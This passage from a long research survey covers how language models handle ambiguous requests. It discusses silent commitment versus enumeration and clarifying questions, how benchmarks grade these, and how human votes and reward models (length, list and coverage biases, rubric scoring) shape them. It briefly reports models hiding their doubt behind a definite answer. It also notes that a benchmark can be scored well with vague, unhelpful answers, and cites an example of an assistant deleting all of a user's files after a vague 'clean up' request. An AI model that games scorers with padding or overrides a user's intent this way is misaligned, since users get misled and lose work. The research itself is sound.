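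Richter and Papadakis used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Most of the tasks were short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. Each of the 378 exercises came in three altered versions: one ambiguous, one with a requirement missing and one with contradictory requirements. A model wrote ten programs for each version, with enough randomness for the programs to differ. The researchers ran them on the benchmark's test inputs and treated programs as equivalent if their outputs always matched.

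All ten programs were equivalent for 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With 25 programs per task, the range was still 23.8% to 61.6%. With ten programs per task on underspecified tasks from HumanEval, another set of short exercises, the range was 76.2% to 89.6%, but those descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that may have shown which reading was intended.

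Agreement does no harm if the programs do what the user wanted, but on 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs were equivalent and wrong, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks. The original tasks can be ambiguous too. One asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, while the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. "Wrong" here means different from what the benchmark's author intended, and another user might have wanted what Claude wrote.

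Richter and Papadakis used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate a system that asks a clarifying question only when its sampled programs differ, with a second model playing the user. The questions raised the share of ambiguous tasks solved from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% solved on the original tasks. On 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything.

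Taking more samples can reveal more of the readings a model would choose, but not readings it never chooses. If a model would choose a second reading 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time (0.9^10). It takes about 300 samples per task to have a 95% chance of catching any reading that the model would choose at least 1% of the time. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of this at more than $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

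These figures describe what the programs did. If a model had written "I've assumed you want the largest number of any type" above its code, the user would have known about the assumption, but the figures would have been the same.

### When the prompt offers a choice

The prompt that Berant and colleagues used listed enumeration as an option, alongside answering and asking, and stated the penalties for questions and words. Besides the small Gemma model, they tested two larger Google models on AmbigQA, with these rates of enumeration:

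| Penalty per word | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 67.4% |
| 0.7 | 22.0% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 25.3% | 58.1% |

The prompt suggested enumeration, so these are not the rates a user would see by default. They show that the models can enumerate readily, and that the rates for two successive generations can differ by a factor of two or three under the same instructions.

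Neither model adjusted well to the penalties. Gemini 3 Flash still enumerated in 58.1% of conversations with a penalty of 5 points per word, at which enumerating rarely improves the reward. It answered ambiguous questions more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Flash (30.6 versus 24.0), but its average reward was lower (−19.9 versus −15.4), largely because it enumerated too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often when they were penalized, rising from 23.6% of conversations with no penalty to 49.6% with a penalty of 20 points per question.

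In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had trouble answering because the question was ambiguous, a document was missing, or the reasoning was too hard. The model could ask the user, search for more documents or reason step by step. GPT-4o correctly attributed 76% of the ambiguous cases to ambiguity, and Llama 3 70B did so for 97%. But only about 40% of all the cases these models attributed to ambiguity were ambiguous. Ambiguous questions made up 250 of the 650 cases, or 38%, so a model that always chose ambiguity would have been right almost as often. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, the search returns a page about London, and the model asks whether the user means London.

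Whether a model asks a clarifying question seems to depend more on whether the prompt suggests asking than on whether the request is ambiguous. If a system prompt encouraged such questions, the model would probably ask many more, including many that users don't need.

### How graders count an enumeration

Published rates also depend on what the grader accepts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to test whether models abstain, meaning that they withhold a definite answer when none is justified. Some of the questions are ambiguous, some have false premises, and some are questions nobody can answer. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges each response. For ambiguous questions, it is told to accept a response that acknowledges the ambiguity, even if the response then answers each possibility, and to reject a single answer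 with no disclaimer.

An enumeration that gives the user every answer therefore counts as abstaining. Su and Cardie's grader would record the same response as a direct answer:

| Response type | Su and Cardie | Sadi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | Answer | Right or wrong | Not abstention |
| Stated assumption | Answer | Right or wrong, with a separate count of assumptions | Probably abstention, since it includes a disclaimer |
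| Hedged answer | Answer | Right or wrong, with hedging recorded separately | Usually abstention |
| Enumeration | Answer | Right or wrong | Abstention |
| Clarifying question | Clarifying question | Abstention | Abstention |

GPT-4o asked for clarification on 0.5% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, but on AbstentionBench it abstained on an average of 69% of the questions where Kirichenko and colleagues wanted abstention. These figures are compatible because the questions differ and the second figure also includes caveats, enumerations and plain admissions of ignorance. A model can therefore score well on AbstentionBench with vague answers that help nobody. The benchmark's judge also makes mistakes; its labels matched human labels on 88% of a checked sample.

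Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention rarer. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 46%, compared with 66% for the ordinary version. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often filled in missing context and gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. This fits "knowing but not showing" more closely than results from asking a model about ambiguity separately, because the doubt arises while the model is working on its answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

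Human graders can also mislabel clarifying questions. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues initially marked many of them as wrong answers. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.85, because both made the same mistake. The researchers noticed this before their analysis and relabelled 247 responses, 238 of which were responses to shortened questions. Without the correction, the error rate on shortened questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 34.5%. A developer who compared models on the uncorrected labels would have favoured the ones that guessed.

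### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, presented in 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and told models to be thorough but efficient. A February 2025 revision went further, with the default "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also mentions clarifying assumptions and uncertain details. Most of the document consists of defaults that users and developers can override.

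The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) applies the idea to actions. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate. The medicine example supported a similar approach. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. The changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and models' limits, among other things, but not ambiguous requests.

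In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a description of its models and partly a target. A low rate of clarifying questions doesn't clearly miss that target, because "when appropriate" sets no threshold and a trivia question seldom justifies an interruption. Whether models state their assumptions is a better test, because doing so adds few words. The closest measurement is the 5.7% that Sadi and colleagues found across five models. These included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but they give no separate figure for it, and their prompt asked for concise answers. This is weak evidence that practice falls short of the guidance, and OpenAI's leading models at the end of 2026 may do better.

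### Silent commitment at scale

When a model silently commits to the wrong reading, it wastes one user's time, or worse. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that the habit also harms society as a whole. They focus less on questions like the Louisville one than on contested words. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. A yes or no from the model hides that some books, such as the Bible, are borderline. An employer who asks which applicant is the most "qualified" may get a name without learning whether the model based its choice on productivity, leadership or fit with the team.

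People and institutions settle the meaning of such words all the time, so the argument depends on how models differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to three differences. Models are cheap and always available, so one way of interpreting a word can reach a huge number of people. Users tend to treat a fluent answer as final, while they might only consider a friend's opinion. And a court gives reasons that others can challenge, whereas users usually have no way to appeal a model's choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also expect early choices to become hard to change. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", its interpretation of the word becomes part of the dataset, and later studies may treat it as fact.

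Even in the Louisville example, when many people use the same model, its mistakes can all affect the same group. Suppose a million people ask the question and 30% of them mean the women's team. If they all use a model that answers for the men's team, the 300,000 who meant the women's team get the wrong answer. If each person instead asks a different acquaintance, and 30% of the acquaintances assume the women's team, more people get the wrong answer (420,000), but they are split evenly between the two groups.

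Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, and a reply to them can start there. Covering more readings also adds text for every user. Fifteen extra words for each of a million people is 15 million words, most of them for people who needed only the first answer. The model still has to choose when it lists several readings, because a model that gives three meanings of "qualified" has decided which three to include, and readers may think the list is complete.

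People also guess at ambiguous references when they could easily ask. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one player tells another what to build in Minecraft. The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions, but these were mostly about the goal of the task, and only one came close to being about an earlier ambiguous reference, such as "that". Language models put in the builder's place at the same points asked about ambiguous references more often than the human builders had, and about the task less often.

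But the builders could safely guess because the other player saw the result. When one of them misunderstood "the previous one" and put a block in the wrong place, the instructor corrected it in the next message. Someone who reads a bare answer from a model has no such evidence of a misunderstanding. The comparison with the builders therefore supports answering one reading, but gives little support for doing so without saying which one.

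Stating the assumption is probably enough for most factual questions. It works less well for contested words, because everyone still sees the model's default meaning first, and people rarely change a default. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing several interpretations side by side, or letting users switch between a best guess and a list of alternatives. They give examples of the harms but don't measure how often they occur, so it is hard to tell how many requests would justify the extra reading. Offering several interpretations seems most justified when the answer affects people who never see it, such as students whose school removes a book, since they can't correct an assumption that only the librarian has read.

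## Human ratings: how preference data treats committed and enumerated answers

Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers. Whether it does depends partly on how people vote between pairs of responses, and the result of a vote depends on how many raters share each reading. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose each rater has one reading in mind and most prefers a short answer to it (a committed answer). Their second choice is an enumeration, which contains the right answer among others, and their last is a short answer to a different reading. If 70 of 100 raters take the Louisville question to be about the men's team, the men's answer beats the enumeration 70 to 30. With three readings, held by 40, 35 and 25 raters, the enumeration beats every committed answer:

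| Raters holding each reading | Reading the committed answer addresses | Votes for committed answer | Votes for enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | The 70 | **70** | 30 |
| 70 / 30 | The 30 | 30 | **70** |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | The 40 | 40 | **60** |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | The 35 | 35 | **65** |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | The 25 | 25 | **75** |

A committed answer wins here only if more than half of the raters share its reading. Votes of this kind would teach a model to commit when one reading dominates and to enumerate when none does, but the cut-off would stay at one half no matter how much harm a wrong answer could do.

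As in the earlier 80/20 example, the result can reverse if a modest share of the majority prefers thoroughness. In the 70/30 case, the enumerated answer wins if more than 29% of the majority prefer it.

Raters do split over readings in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Judgments clearly diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, 20% and 22% involved responses that took different valid readings of an underspecified request, or roughly 8% and 5% of all pairs. For example, when asked to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust database and another displayed a command prompt. Length played a part in more of the disagreements (38% and 44%), so raters don't agree on whether shorter is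 better.

Developers often keep only the majority's choice, which makes a 70–30 split look unanimous. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Even when trained on every vote, standard reward models were slightly worse than chance at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response scored 0.58 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

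### Why votes can reject the better response

A vote records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. In the earlier expected-value calculation for the 70/30 case, with a penalty of 0.7 points a word, the men's answer scored 66.5 and the enumeration 86. Compared with the short answer, the enumeration's extra words lose 10.5 points for a rater who means the men's team, while a rater who means the women's team gains 89.5. With 100 raters, the enumeration loses the vote 70 to 30, even though the 30 gain 2,685 points in total and the 70 lose 735.

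Votes can also wrongly favor the enumeration. Suppose that in the 40/35/25 case the committed answer has 5 words, the enumeration has 35, and each word lowers the score by 2.5 points. The committed answer then has an expected score of 27.5 and the enumeration 12.5. The enumeration still wins 60 to 40, because the 60 raters who meant one of the other two readings prefer a long response to a wrong answer.

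Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. A rater's reading of an ambiguous request fits this definition. The paper's example is an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and prefer responses that don't mention Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on applicants' votes makes the assistant mention the grants less. This saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Leaving out the less common reading of an ambiguous request involves the same tradeoff.

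Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from an 18th-century voting rule. For *n* responses, where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of votes that *a* gets against *b*, the Borda count can be written as

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

This is the average share of the vote the response wins against each of the others. The proof assumes that votes are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score.

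A Borda count depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose the pool for the Louisville question starts with the men's answer, the women's answer and the enumeration. Then add four answers about other sports, which no rater had in mind, and let raters who find both responses in a pair useless split their votes evenly:

| Response | Votes against men's answer | Against women's answer | Against enumeration | Against each off-topic answer | Average, 3 responses | Average, 7 responses |
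|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's answer | – | 70 | 70 | 85 | **70** | 80 |
| Women's answer | 30 | – | 30 | 65 | 30 | 53 |
| Enumeration | 30 | 70 | – | 100 | 50 | **83** |

In the larger pool, the enumeration gets the highest score even though it still loses to the men's answer 70 to 30. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says Borda count favours "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support". A reward model could therefore favour enumerations that most raters would reject in a direct comparison. In practice, though, chat models generate the pool, and if a model nearly always commits to one reading, raters have few enumerations to vote on.

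Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of expected values from such votes, however many there are. The votes do give the correct order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response. Ambiguity breaks that condition. For example, the men's answer is worth 96.5 points to some raters and −3.5 to others, while the enumeration is worth 86 to everyone.

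### Measuring the strength of a preference

The same problem can arise without any disagreement between people. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat requests as the voters. A model that can't tell certain requests apart has to use one strategy for all of them. The strategy with the highest total value may be a compromise, such as an enumeration, that isn't the best for any single request, so it can lose the vote.

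Zhao and colleagues mention a workaround in which raters declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the 70/30 case, the 70 would probably call it a tie, since the enumeration costs them only a few seconds of reading, and the 30 would vote for the enumeration. If each tie counts as half a vote, the enumeration wins 65 to 35. They think it is more promising to collect a small amount of graded feedback, such as flags on especially poor responses.

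Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected graded feedback by asking five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They gathered more than 25,000 judgments, each of which the raters reported took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary vote. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on votes. The payments were hypothetical, and the study didn't analyse ambiguous requests separately. In the 70/30 case, raters who answered in line with their gains and losses would favour the enumeration by 19.5 points on average.

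Inconsistent votes may also give some information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that people choose almost at random when little is at stake for them and more reliably when much is. Suppose the 70 raters, with 10.5 points each at stake, choose the short answer only 63% of the time, while the other 30, with 89.5 points each at stake, choose the enumeration 99% of the time. The enumeration then gets 56% of the votes. But if raters respond twice as strongly to the same stakes, its share falls to 48% and it loses.

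Gölz and colleagues proved that even under this assumption, one vote per person isn't enough to guarantee the highest average value. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) investigates how many times the same person must compare two models on the same task. Gölz and colleagues also found that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that holds up in votes against any rival, has a better worst-case guarantee than standard training. But it wouldn't help in the 70/30 case if each rater voted consistently, because it would choose the men's answer, which beats every other response in the pool.

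### What real votes favour

Some human votes favour direct answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets for features that predict which response wins, after adjusting for length. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions was associated with a win rate 7 points higher, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting with one 14 points lower. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers had an 8-point advantage.

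The pattern doesn't hold in every dataset. In PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, definitive opinions were at an 8-point disadvantage. In Community Alignment, another dataset, saying that the answer depended on the user's preferences and circumstances made almost no difference. These are all correlations. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results don't cover questions like the Louisville one, and the features they report don't include enumeration.

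### Rating a question by what it leads to

Raters may undervalue clarifying questions because they have to judge them before seeing the answer that follows. This is the hypothesis of Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspect that rating a single turn favours a complete but presumptuous answer over a question that looks incomplete. Their alternative rates the conversation after a second turn, which they simulate:

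1. The program takes a question with several reference answers and creates one simulated user for each answer.
2. The chat model proposes clarifying questions and a direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and a model gives a final answer based on the reply.
4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer is scored against the same users.
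5. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one in training. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

For the Louisville question, "Two" satisfies one of the two simulated users and scores 0.5. Asking "Men's or women's?" scores 1 if the model can then answer for either team. If it can answer only for the men's team, asking also scores 0.5, and the tie goes to the direct answer. Because each answer is represented by one simulated user, the rule would prefer asking even if 95% of real users meant the men's team. The burden of an extra turn counts only in a tie.

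Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models to ask clarifying questions and then tuned them on preferences between candidate questions. One version used the simulated second turn. Another used scores from Starling, a reward model trained on millions of single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 AmbigQA questions:

| Base model | Before preference tuning | Single-turn scores | Simulated second turn |
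|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | **32.8** |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | **36.5** |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | **33.9** |

The second turn added 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-turn scores, which supports using later turns to judge which question to ask. But every model in the table always asks a question, so the comparison doesn't test whether single-turn rating makes models answer too soon. The responses also weren't rated by people.

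The researchers also trained models that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly and scored 24.3, well below the 32.8 for always asking. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random with the same share of direct answers.

The simulated users may have made asking for clarification look more useful than it is. They knew the target answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still hint at it. On unambiguous questions, where there should be nothing to clarify, always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3.

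The study doesn't test enumeration in a single response, which the researchers leave to future work. Their exact-match rule would score "Men's team: two. Women's team: none" as zero, because the whole response matches neither answer. If the rule accepted any response that contained the right answer, the enumeration would satisfy both users in one turn. It would then tie with a successful clarifying question, or beat it if the enumeration counted as a direct answer.

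### Raters who did not write the request

Many raters judge responses to requests that other people wrote, so they have to guess what was meant and may notice only one reading. AmbigQA takes its questions from a dataset in which up to five annotators had answered each one. AmbigQA's own annotators, who were looking for ambiguity, found about 2.6 times as many answers to the ambiguous questions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a similar limit when people labelled the emotions in others' posts. Their labels closely matched the writers' own when the wording was explicit, but less so when clear cues were missing.

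A rater who hasn't thought of the women's team may see the second half of the Louisville enumeration as padding. The enumeration may also alert them to the other reading. If they then realize they don't know which team the user meant, they have a reason to prefer the enumeration, even if they first thought of the men's team. If all 100 raters reason this way, the enumeration wins 100 to 0 instead of losing 70 to 30. Instructions to raters could therefore greatly affect the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving raters an "unsure" option, partly because frequent use of it can reveal ambiguous items.

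Another approach is to tell raters what the user wanted. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this with follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might include the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". The study used 1,881 requests that three language models had all judged to need more context, with about nine question-answer pairs per request. Raters compared two models' responses in three settings: without context, with context for the raters only, and with context for both the raters and the models. For each model pair and setting, three people judged each of 100 examples.

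Context made the raters agree somewhat more. Without it, 66% to 71% of judgments matched the majority, depending on the model pair. That share rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points when only the raters had the context, and by 3.0 to 8.7 points when the models had it too. Only the 8.7-point rise was statistically significant. Agreement was modest throughout. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if a tie were a third random choice.

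The human win rates changed more (the remaining votes were ties):

| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.2% / **48.8%** | 40.9% / **50.5%** | **52.8%** / 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | **58.8%** / 37.5% | **45.9%** / 36.5% | **55.6%** / 24.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 38.8% / **54.1%** | 36.7% / **50.0%** | **49.4%** / 34.5% |

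With people as raters, two of the three rankings reversed when both the raters and the models received the context, but none reversed when only the raters did. The reversals may therefore show mainly that some models use extra information better than others. With language models as raters, giving context to the raters alone reversed all three rankings.

Raters with context also cited style, length or other surface features less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points. This suggests that raters prefer polished responses partly because they don't know what the user needed. However, the results are mostly about missing detail, since GPT-4o classified only 1.87% of the 3,580 requests in the initial sample as ambiguous, compared with 18% as incomplete and 76% as open-ended.

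Even when raters are given context, their votes can undervalue an enumerated answer. If 70% of raters learn that the user meant the men's team and 30% learn that it was the women's, a short answer about the men's team may still beat an answer covering both by 70 to 30. The reward model also won't know which context each rater had unless the developer includes it in the input. A developer could instead ask for a graded score under each reading and weight the scores by how often users mean it. This would count the enumerated answer's large benefit to the 30% as well as its small loss to the 70%, but it requires an estimate of how common each reading is among users, which preference datasets seldom provide.

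## Tests of reward models: length, coverage and formatting biases

A reward model is trained on which response each rater chose, not on the rater's reasons. If raters often choose longer responses because they contain more, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and then it will also give padded responses higher scores. A model judge, which is a chat model that a developer prompts to grade responses in place of people, can have the same fault.

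Researchers have measured several such biases, mostly on requests that aren't ambiguous. Comparing "Two, in 1980 and 1986" with "Men's team: two (1980 and 1986). Women's team: none." illustrates what the results imply for enumeration.

| Property | How the enumeration differs | How a scorer's taste changes its score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 words instead of 5 | A taste for longer text raises it; a taste for brevity lowers it |
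| Coverage | Answers two readings instead of one | A taste for more points raises it, even if nobody meant the second reading |
| Format | Has labels, like a list | A taste for lists raises it |
| Certainty | Shows that the question could mean two things | A taste for confident wording lowers it, if the scorer takes the second answer as a sign of doubt |

If a reward model prefers the enumeration, the vote alone doesn't show whether length, coverage or format is responsible. Each needs its own test.

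### Length

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described a "verbosity bias" in early model judges, which favoured longer answers even if those answers were less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. All the judges it tested were susceptible, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others.

Newer reward models have a different problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths problems, where an answer can grow without becoming any more or less correct. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). It then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, which brought the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

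| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long, but usually picked the correct one when it was much longer. The other four scored 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected.

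A small model's padded rewrite may be clumsy, so a somewhat lower score could be fair, but a correct solution should still score higher than a wrong one. The extra words contained no further answer, so the experiment shows how reward models treat padding, not how they treat an answer to a second reading that some users meant.

On the more varied responses of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, longer responses still tended to score higher. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models. These figures mix responses to different requests, and some requests need longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same request, the correlation averaged 0.10 in absolute value. Training compares responses to the same request, so this lower figure is probably the better guide to whether a short answer would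 score lower than one that lists every reading.

*PIKA* (2025) reports a similarly mild effect. Its reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and picked the longest on 30.8% of them, compared with 20% expected by chance. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, but they averaged more than 5,000 characters, so this test is very different from a choice between one sentence and two.

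Small preferences can add up in training, and the effect depends on the kind of request. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), answers to general requests averaged 668 tokens (words or pieces of words) before training. After training with a reward model, the average was 400 tokens for models trained on maths prompts and 729 for those trained on chat prompts. On maths problems, every trained model's answers stayed fairly close to their original length.

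### When extra words deserve credit

A scorer shouldn't ignore length altogether, because a longer response can include an answer that some users need, as in the 70/30 Louisville case. Length bias is only the part of a scorer's preference for longer responses that the added content doesn't justify.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They treat a response's quality as the sum of its desirability (qualities such as correctness and consistency) and its "information mass" (the amount of information it contains). They estimate information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the request. Repeating a paragraph makes a response longer but adds almost nothing to this measure.

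They then had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own responses against ordinary ones:

- Pasting the same response three times made it lose more often than it won.
- Filling a response with broad, unrelated details, at a similar level of information, also made it lose.
- Asking for a detailed response made it win more often, and asking for a concise one made it win less often.

A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary responses from 50% to 70%. The judge therefore seems to have rewarded information rather than length itself. A response that answers several readings of a request should benefit, since a second answer adds information.

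But entropy doesn't measure whether anyone needs the information. The women's record adds about the same amount of information to a response whether 30% of users meant the women's team or 0.1% did. A judge that rewards only information would reward both additions equally, and in the 0.1% case that reward would be coverage bias.

People also prefer longer responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. The length figure comes from comparing responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't separate useful detail from padding.

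### Lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used several scorers to compare responses that contained a list with the same responses after the list formatting was removed. Across the 200 pairs, a scorer that ignored format would choose the list version about half the time.

| Scorer | Preferred the list |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 93.5% |
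| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.8% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 84.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 50.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 50.0% |

Two scorers did not show the preference, so it isn't inevitable. ArmoRM rates several specific qualities of a response, which may leave less room for format to influence the result. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, but its preference for lists grew in the process.

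Very little data can bias a reward model toward lists. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 71,600 pairs after removing every response with a list, and it chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list won, equal to 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. If raters in a real dataset often preferred labelled answers when questions were ambiguous, a reward model could easily learn to favour labels on every kind of question.

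Reward models don't always favor structured formatting more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of reward models and people on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. The reward models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of the pairs. Some of this preference is justified, because labels can help a reader find the right answer in a list. But a paragraph may still score lower than a list that gives the same two answers, purely because of how it looks.

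### Breadth at equal length

Bharadwaj and colleagues also came close to testing coverage with length held roughly constant. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses to touch on many aspects of a topic in little detail, and then to write versions of about the same length that went deeper into the most relevant aspect. For example, the broad version of a response on the benefits of exercise mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being, while the deeper one explains how losing visceral fat lowers the risk of diabetes.

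Reward models scored the broad version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Model judges also favored it more than people did. This looks like a coverage bias, since the scorers gave credit for mentioning a point even when the response said little about it.

The evidence is limited because the 100 questions were unambiguous and all about language-technology research, and the researchers did the human ratings themselves. In the example they print, the broad version also labels each point, so a preference for lists could explain part of the result. The broad versions are also more like hedged answers than enumerations, which are specific about each reading.

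### Checklists

Rubric grading rewards coverage most explicitly. A rubric is a checklist for one request, and a model grader marks which items a response meets. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, gives each item between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that a response's score is the sum of the points for the items it meets, divided by the total positive points. Scores below zero count as zero.

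Suppose the rubric for the medicine question gives 5 points for the correct adult dose, 3 for the correct child dose and 2 for advice to check the label. A response with only the adult dose scores 50%, and one with both doses scores 80%. Adding the dose for a cat leaves the score at 80% unless the rubric deducts points for irrelevant doses. Extra coverage can therefore raise the score but rarely lowers it.

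Longer answers tend to score higher on rubrics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, default or detailed responses to clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median response grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 800 to 2,500, and both models' scores rose with length. The detailed responses presumably also contained more useful content, so not all of the rise is bias.

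HealthBench Professional, a related test, charges for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment as

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

where *s* is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and *ℓ* is the length in characters. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, puts *c* at 0.0000294. On a 100-point scale, that is about 0.3 points per 100 characters, or roughly 0.02 points a word. The lowest penalty that Berant and colleagues tried was 0.1 points a word, about five times as much. Fifteen words on a second reading would lose about a quarter of a point, so almost any rubric item they satisfied would pay for them.

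The adjustment still adds up over long answers. KMed-31B's responses averaged about 4,400 characters and lost 7 points, while GPT-5.6-sol's averaged 3,100 and lost about 3. In the MDIA team's own data, responses under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they left out required points. The average was 0.68 for responses between 2,000 and 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The team told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its score improved as the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789.

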